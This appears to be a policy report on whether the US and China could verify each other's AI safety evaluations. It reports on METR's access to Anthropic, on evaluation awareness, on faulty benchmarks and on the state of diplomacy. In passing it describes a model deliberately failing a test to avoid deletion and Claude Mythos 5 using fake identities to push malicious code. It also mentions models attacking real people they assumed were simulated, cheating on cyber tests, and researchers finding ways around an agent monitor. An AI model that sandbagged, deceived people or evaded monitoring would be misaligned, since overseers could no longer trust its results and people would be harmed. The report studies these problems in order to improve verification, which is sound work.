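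An evaluator that has the weights knows exactly which model it is testing. It can keep its questions on its own machines, remove the model's safeguards and repeat the test as often as it likes. This prevents most of the ways a host could falsify a result, but it doesn't help with models that the developer has chosen not to publish. It also doesn't show that the developer's own online service runs the published version.

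A Chinese laboratory could run Kimi K3 itself and dispute the 32.2 per cent figure, but it could not check the American average because, according to Shen, the study did not name the models behind it. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, and its DeepSeek evaluation discussed the spread of Chinese models and their risks to American national security. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that CAISI had commercial as well as scientific aims, even if its measurements were sound.

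Evaluators in China have less access to their rival's models. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes how leading American companies keep their best models closed while Chinese developers have embraced openness. Outsiders can usually test a closed model only through its public interface, where the safeguards are active and the company can close their account. Concordia AI, a research organisation in Beijing, has included American models in its published risk tests since 2025. These are black-box tests of products already on the market, not government inspections.

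This difference affects what each side would gain from an agreement. The US government can already learn a good deal about Chinese models without one, whereas the Chinese government would need cooperation to learn as much about American models. The American advantage will last only as long as Chinese developers publish their most capable models.

### METR's work inside the companies

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the best-documented example of a third party that sees a developer's secrets and publishes its conclusions. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

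METR has gained more access over time, and the information it can't publish has become more important. The table's details on the GPT-5 evaluation come from Sato, a METR employee, and its details on the four-company study come from *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary. The Anthropic entries draw on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

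| METR's work | Non-public material it saw | What readers did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances | Details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning; no effect on the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | The unredacted draft |
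| Study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, their written reasoning and other evidence about control of the agents | Non-public evidence that a company did not approve for release |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR has criticised the companies it works with. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to, among other things, Anthropic's reliance on a survey of a small sample of staff. In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described several new ways around OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, after testing the system for three weeks.

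Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and says its purpose is to let evaluators see safety-relevant material that the company cannot publish and tell the public what they conclude from it. Some of this material would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

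### The November 2026 assessment

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews. According to a list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training, the use of computing power and forecasts for a future model.

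The team worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment was therefore closer to a financial audit than to a safety evaluation, and it did not test whether any model could do something dangerous.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up, but described that guess as substantially uncertain.

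Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

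Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would therefore have let readers confirm or challenge METR's interpretation.

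The arrangement revealed facts that the public would otherwise have missed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. It also thought that the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

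Anthropic kept control of the access, however. It could decline individual requests, and halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, according to Bot Mutiny. Between partners, a dropped check is disappointing, but the evaluator can report it honestly. Under an arms control agreement, a host with the same power could stop any inspection that was going badly for it.

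### What a rival government could conclude

A Chinese official who read the assessment would learn that an outside team with unusual access had found a speed-up, roughly how large it was, and how uncertain the team was, but could check very little of this. Mowshowitz observes that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting change look much more likely, but nobody in Beijing can test those models.

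In METR's published analysis, the main calculation used a combined index of many benchmarks and gave a speed-up of 1.9 times. Other assumptions about the same index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A government that accepted every score could therefore still choose a low estimate to dismiss the finding or a high one to raise the alarm.

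METR's criticism of Anthropic is a reason to believe METR's findings, since an evaluator under the company's influence would probably have been kinder. But a suspicious government might answer that reports of rapid progress can also help an American company impress investors or discourage competitors. In a joint verification scheme, the third party would usually be reporting a more favorable finding, that a model is safe enough to comply. A rival would have even less reason to trust that finding if the host had removed most of the evidence.

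Anthropic's redactions also illustrate the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The company removed what would be useful to other AI developers, which is also what a rival state would most like to know. It would presumably remove more if it expected Chinese officials to be the main readers. METR acted somewhat like an information barrier, except that its answer was a judgement on which its own team was not unanimous, rather than the result of applying criteria agreed in advance.

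In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A more precise claim, such as that a model completed 19 of 100 agreed tasks, partly avoids this problem because it is clear what would make it false, but it covers much less than a claim that the model is safe.

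METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the organisation is too small and too close to the AI companies, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of income. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and assigned a colleague without this conflict of interest to review that person's work.

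These ties reduce the value of METR's work for American readers less than Gyges suggests, because METR has published unwelcome findings despite them. They would matter more to officials in Beijing, who would also notice that METR is American. METR says it works with AISI, belongs to a NIST consortium and advises the European Union's AI Office.

After its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR said its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process, as a rival state might.

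### Who could stand between two states

A third party between the United States and China would need the skill to test a frontier model, access to one, and the confidence of both governments. It would also become a target for spies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March 2026 and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but counted both incidents as near misses. An organisation holding two rival states' secrets would attract much more capable attackers.

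The evaluator could also cause an incident. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities during an AISI test and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. If a Chinese institute had been running the test, Washington might have suspected a deliberate attack.

An international agency would have the strongest legal position, because both governments could approve its rules and its duties would not end when a company withdrew an invitation. Precedents include the IAEA's work with Washington and Moscow on secret warhead material and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's worldwide monitoring network. But a member state can exploit an international mission for espionage, as the CIA did with inspection teams in Iraq. Skilled evaluators are also scarce. Gyges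 puts METR's staff at about 35, and a new agency would have to compete with AI companies for specialists.

A state without frontier developers might seem more impartial. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia build expertise in verification. Australia has no leading AI company to protect and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. It hosts 21 of the test-ban treaty's monitoring facilities, and it rescued the treaty in 1996 by taking the text to the United Nations General Assembly after negotiations that required consensus had stalled.

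The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it presents Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body. The problem is more than reputation, because although Australia may have no use for a stolen training method, it shares intelligence with a country that does. Australia is also still developing its expertise. The government has given its new AI safety institute 29.9 million dollars over four years, and the institute has no explicit mandate for verification. An agreement with Anthropic provides for joint safety evaluations with this institute and its American, British and Japanese counterparts, which would improve Australia's expertise but tie it more closely to one side.

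Singapore is a more credible intermediary between the United States and China. Its safety institute took part in the enclave trial of Google's Gemini model, and the Singapore Consensus involved researchers from both countries. But there is no public record of a similar trial with a Chinese developer.

The existing network of government institutes already has much of the skill that the other candidates lack. Some of its members have tested closed American models, and its joint exercises have given them practice in comparing methods. But the network was founded without China, and two of its leading members have jointly tested a Chinese model for its ability to attack computers, so Beijing would see it as the other side's inspectorate. Chinese institutes could join an exercise on an open-weight model without putting anyone's weights at risk. This would test whether the teams could agree on a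 score, but not whether either government would open a closed model to the network.

A jointly staffed team would let each government rely on its own specialists instead of an outsider's word. The best precedent is the 1988 nuclear experiment, but the visiting scientists there worked beside a borehole, with equipment that the host could restrict. A team with the access METR had at Anthropic would see estimates of algorithmic progress and details of training, and half its members would report to the rival government. Such a team could probably work only if it saw far less than METR did and used equipment both sides trusted to answer a narrow question. It would then face the same unsolved problems as enclaves and proofs.

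## How much a verified evaluation result says about safety

Suppose an enclave, a proof or a trusted third party has worked as intended. The inspector is sure that the host tested its declared model on the hundred agreed cyberattack tasks and that the model completed nineteen, just under the limit. The inspector's government still wants to know whether the model could help someone carry out a serious attack. A true score can mislead the government if the test ended too soon, the tasks were faulty, the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested, or the model has changed since.

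### Scores rise with effort

A model working on a hard task uses tokens to write plans, issue commands, read the results and correct its mistakes, and evaluators normally stop the attempt after a fixed number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this cap matters. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and they made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five without. The team also used earlier results from two cyber tests at AISI, where most of them work.

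Larger token budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models gained the most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in its suite of short cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. If the same held for the invented hundred tasks, a model that completed 19 with a small budget could complete as many as 27 with a large one.

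AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. For the most capable models it tested, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. On one cyber range, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none could complete it.

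The effect varies too much for evaluators to correct every score by the same amount. On the medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger budget barely helped one model on a cyber benchmark. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

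*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety also depends on the test's format and on the software around the model. It predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge what models know about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it did not test those subjects. Multiple-choice answers are the easiest kind to prove cryptographically, so if the prediction is right, the results that are easiest to verify would misjudge this knowledge.

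Two states could specify the budget and format in their agreement so that both ran the same test. But an attacker who obtained the model would not be bound by that budget.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists signs that evaluators have relied on to follow what models are doing and that are now weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure does not measure how often the model acted differently as a result.

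A model's written reasoning can also understate its awareness of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 per cent and 11 per cent.

Anthropic has therefore looked in its models' internal signals for awareness of being tested. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, those signals linked this awareness to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell how far to discount the results.

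Experiments on how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour have had mixed results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research described an experiment in which removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated had at most small effects on the answers.

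*SayDo* (2026) compared models' behaviour on hazardous tasks, from chat to controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole gap, and the model suspected every test but never suspected one in ordinary use, it would act unsafely in 24 per cent of test episodes and 39 per cent of real ones. The comparison can't establish that suspicion caused the gap, because the tasks that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated evaluation, but carried out the hazardous instruction. The study found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes.

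A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. After Mythos 5 targeted real people during a British cyber evaluation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

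According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. The two organisations cooperate closely and were studying the same incident. Rival governments would share less evidence and have more reason to choose the explanation that suited them.

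Training can make the distinction even harder to draw. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness. The paper argues that once a model is known to behave differently in tests and in use, developers should narrow their safety claims about it, whatever causes the difference.

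A model's awareness of being tested is mainly a problem for tests of what it *tends* to do. On a test of what it *can* do, such as the hundred cyberattack tasks, an aware model would get a misleading score only if it deliberately held back. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. One case does not show how common this is, but an enclave or a cryptographic proof would have certified that score as genuine.

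Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter a model's awareness that it is being tested, including awareness that does not appear in its written reasoning. This access also poses the greatest risk to the weights, so the two states would have to choose between a result they could interpret with more confidence and a test that exposed less of the model.

### Faulty and familiar questions

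Even tests that specialists have checked carefully can contain many faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects, scored automatically by running tests on the model's code. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

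That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. The most common fault was a scoring program that accepted only one way of writing the solution, even when others worked. If no model could honestly solve those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, so their remaining failures were weak evidence of their limits.

The same audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen some of the material before. Each could reproduce details of problems or official solutions, which had been on the public internet. Familiar questions raise a model's score without any increase in skill. Overly strict scoring lowers scores but does not cancel this out, because the two errors affect different models and tasks by different amounts.

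OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A largely automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some of the scoring programs accepted incomplete solutions.

If 30 of the two states' 100 tasks were impossible to pass, a score of 19 would be 19 out of a possible 70, or 27 per cent. The limit of 20 would then be much looser than the negotiators intended.

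Secrecy makes such faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could read the questions, the official solutions and the scoring programs. Under mutual privacy, the host would see none of these, so the inspector would have to find its own mistakes. Programming also has clearer right answers than much of biology.

A model may also reach the goal without using the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests but warns that the monitor may miss some cases. A configuration error made one test impossible, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert.

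### Changes after the test

Developers often keep working on a model while outsiders test it. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's first evaluation used the older version. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to solve both of the cyber ranges AISI had at the time.

A commitment to the weights would reveal that kind of change, but a model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Someone may connect it to better tools or run it for longer. AISI notes that more people can afford large token budgets as prices fall. A model that tested safely under the limit in March, with a token budget few attackers would pay for, might be well over it by December.

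### Kilotons and scores

Negotiators of the nuclear test limit argued for years about measurement, but they had advantages that AI negotiators would lack.

| | Yield of a nuclear test | Score on a test of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Energy released, in kilotons | The share of chosen tasks a model completes |
| Limit | 150 kilotons | No agreed measure or unit in which to set one |
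| Expected error | A factor of 1.3 for on-site measurement | No agreed range |
| How to check the method | Compare it with explosions of known yield | No model whose true danger anyone knows |
| After the measurement | The explosion is over | The model, its tools and its budget can change |

The dispute over yield was about whether the uncertainty was a factor of 1.3 or 2. AISI's estimate of the length of cyber task that the best models could handle changed by a factor of seven when only the token budget changed. Some of that change is a real difference in what the models can do with more tokens, not measurement error in the usual sense. But two governments would have to agree on which budget represented the danger before they could discuss error.

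A test can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. The longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite take humans up to 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of them, so the upper end of their estimated ability became very uncertain. Evaluators then have to invent harder tasks, and results on the new tasks can't be compared directly with results on the old ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI itself cautions against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

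Yield was also an imperfect measure of what worried governments, since a 140-kiloton bomb is still dangerous. The treaty worked as a limit because both sides had agreed that yield mattered, and nobody asked inspectors to certify that Soviet weapons were harmless.

### The case for narrow claims

An AI agreement could be equally modest, without requiring anyone to agree on what "safe" means. Inspectors might certify only that a model had completed nineteen of the hundred tasks, using named software, with ten attempts at each task and 50 million tokens per attempt.

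A verified result is most useful when the score is high. Short budgets, deliberate failure and overly strict scoring all make a model look less capable than it is, so a model that exceeds the limit on unfamiliar tasks without cheating has shown that it can do them. An agreement could use that result to trigger stronger safeguards or a delay. A low score would give much weaker grounds for relaxing safeguards.

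Repeating a fixed test would also help the two sides compare successive models, provided they kept the budget and software the same. They would need a large set of tasks, because progress is uneven. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

Governments would still have to agree on the test, and some already keep theirs secret. The United States uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for a public set of evaluations alongside it, with the methods and uncertainty stated. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing effort and now runs an AI company. He responds to the objection that publication would help evaders by saying that people trust the algorithms protecting federal systems because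 they are public.

The reply is convincing for evaluation methods but less so for test questions. A good cipher stays secure after publication because the key is still secret, whereas a test question loses much of its value once a model has trained on it. Two states could publish the rules for scoring, budgets and attempts while keeping the tasks private, but then outsiders could not check the tasks for faults.

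### What a rival learns from the result

A reliable result about a dangerous ability is also valuable intelligence. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. It succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards on the pre-release version it tested, so the result does not show what the public can do with the model.

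If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. OpenAI was already selling the model when AISI published. If it had been a secret government model, a rival could have learned from those two figures how reliably and cheaply its opponent could attack a well-defended network. A high score on a biology test could similarly reveal that a state had a model capable of helping with weapons.

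Low scores can be sensitive too, because they may show that a state has fallen behind. More informative evaluations also reveal more to rivals. AISI recommends reporting how performance rises with the budget, which is good scientific practice, but the same curve would be useful to a rival planning its defences.

Warhead inspectors faced a similar problem and designed equipment that displays only pass or fail. If AI tests used this kind of display, the inspector would learn that the model had completed fewer than twenty tasks, but not whether it had completed nineteen or three.

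Reporting only a pass or fail would protect the host, but the inspector would not see scores rising towards the limit. Three successive models that scored 4, 11 and 18 would all pass, and the next might fail by a wide margin. The inspector also could not tell whether a model near the limit had passed by luck, or whether the test was broken. If most of the tasks were impossible, every model would pass, but a full set of scores would show that no model had ever solved them. AISI objects that a pass or fail, like any single number, hides how much compute the evaluator allowed, although two states could fix that amount in advance.

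Some information would still leak. An inspector who could choose a new threshold each time would need at most seven answers to work out a whole-number score between 0 and 100. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the detail of each answer.

A failed evaluation would reveal more than any other result. When a warhead passes inspection, the inspector learns only that the host's declaration was true, and a failure suggests that the host is cheating. But an honest host whose AI model fails an evaluation reveals to its rival that it has a dangerous capability. A state that expected to fail would therefore have a strong reason to refuse the test, and its rival could draw conclusions from the refusal.

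## What the United States and China have agreed and where trust fails

Neither the United States nor China has yet offered or refused such a test. Since 2024 their leaders have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. As of early December 2026, neither government has published any text from these meetings that commits it to safety evaluations, inspections or verification.

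### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement concerned each country's own chain of command and gave neither country a way to verify the other's compliance.

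Observers disagree about what was wrong with the Geneva talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society thinks neither side sent institutions with both technical skill and authority over frontier models. Beijing may also have wanted something different from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks once had. The channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

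President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, as the newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

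Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they were the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

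Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same. Each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text, however, still calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

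Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of this meeting differ more. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as a joint decision, and did not report whether the round of talks due in November had taken place.

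Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" instead and reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

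Bessent gave the most specific account the next day in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone's choice of target. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

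### How much the record can show

If these texts were the only agreement between the two states with the limit of twenty cyberattack tasks, neither state would have to run the hundred tasks, report its model's score or let anyone check it. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Lonergan (2026) concludes that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control, because they restrain neither side and include no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to become less opaque to each other and avoid accidental escalation.

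The record is reasonable evidence of what the two governments are willing to endorse in public. Before the September summit, the China specialist Samm Sacks said a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but the leaders only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The leaders have since done roughly that, and have kept AI on the agenda through three meetings in a year of disputes over trade and technology.

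However, public statements are a poor guide to private positions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American officials were discussing guardrails with China in September while Trump publicly rejected them. A government could also do the reverse, praising dialogue in public with no intention of opening a laboratory to its rival.

The record also cannot show what either government would do after a serious accident. A shared scare might make inspections acceptable, or each side might blame the other and stop talking. The two governments already had a means of communication in 1999, but Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

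### Copying, chips and spies

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the charge "groundless" and has accused Washington of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

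This dispute matters for joint evaluations because keeping the weights secret does not prevent distillation, which uses a model's outputs. A host that let an inspector question its best model might suspect the inspector of collecting training data. A hundred tasks would yield little such data, but American officials who already accuse Chinese companies of copying models through ordinary customer access would probably want strict limits on what an inspector could ask and keep.

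China's main complaint is about American export controls on advanced chips. The US Commerce Department tightened these on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, extending them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier, was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. If an evaluation used American enclaves, China might have to trust the same American hardware that it complains about being denied.

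The timing of such measures also creates distrust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Tsinghua posted her article on 3 September. Washington made its accusations of copying five days later, shortly before the first round of talks, and tightened the chip rules just before Shenzhen. A Chinese official could see this sequence as bad faith, though an American official could answer that the government has to respond to theft when it finds it.

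Each side also distrusts the other's products. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database described a "backdoor vulnerability" in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on security grounds. Asia Society adds that the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that adversaries might get around its safeguards. Such a rule would make it illegal for a Chinese inspector to query the model.

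Nothing the two governments have published includes inspections, so they have not had to say whether they would regard each other's inspectors as spies. There is good reason to think they would. Nvidia's chief executive resigned before the Shenzhen meeting over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In a related objection quoted by aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into systems for risk assessment or technology review that the United States had defined alone. She objects to one-sided rules, not to review itself, and supports exchanging evaluation methods on equal terms.

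### Military use and suspicion of motives

Lonergan finds that both countries want AI's military advantages but fear some of its consequences, especially for decisions about nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

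A test of hacking ability would measure something that both governments might want for themselves. Asia Society considers cyber operations particularly sensitive, given Chinese operations against American infrastructure and American complaints about stolen technology. It suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be easier to discuss because neither government wants those capabilities to spread. Xiao is more hopeful about cyber risks and would start with cyber and biological misuse, but only by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. On either view, it would be difficult to start by testing what the other state's own models could do in an attack.

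Both sides also question why the other wants to talk. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argue that Washington called for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and they expect more restrictions to follow. Trump has said that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States, and the National Institute for Public Policy also expects a slowdown to favour China. The two sides disagree about who is ahead, but their suspicions give each government a reason to treat talks as a delaying tactic.

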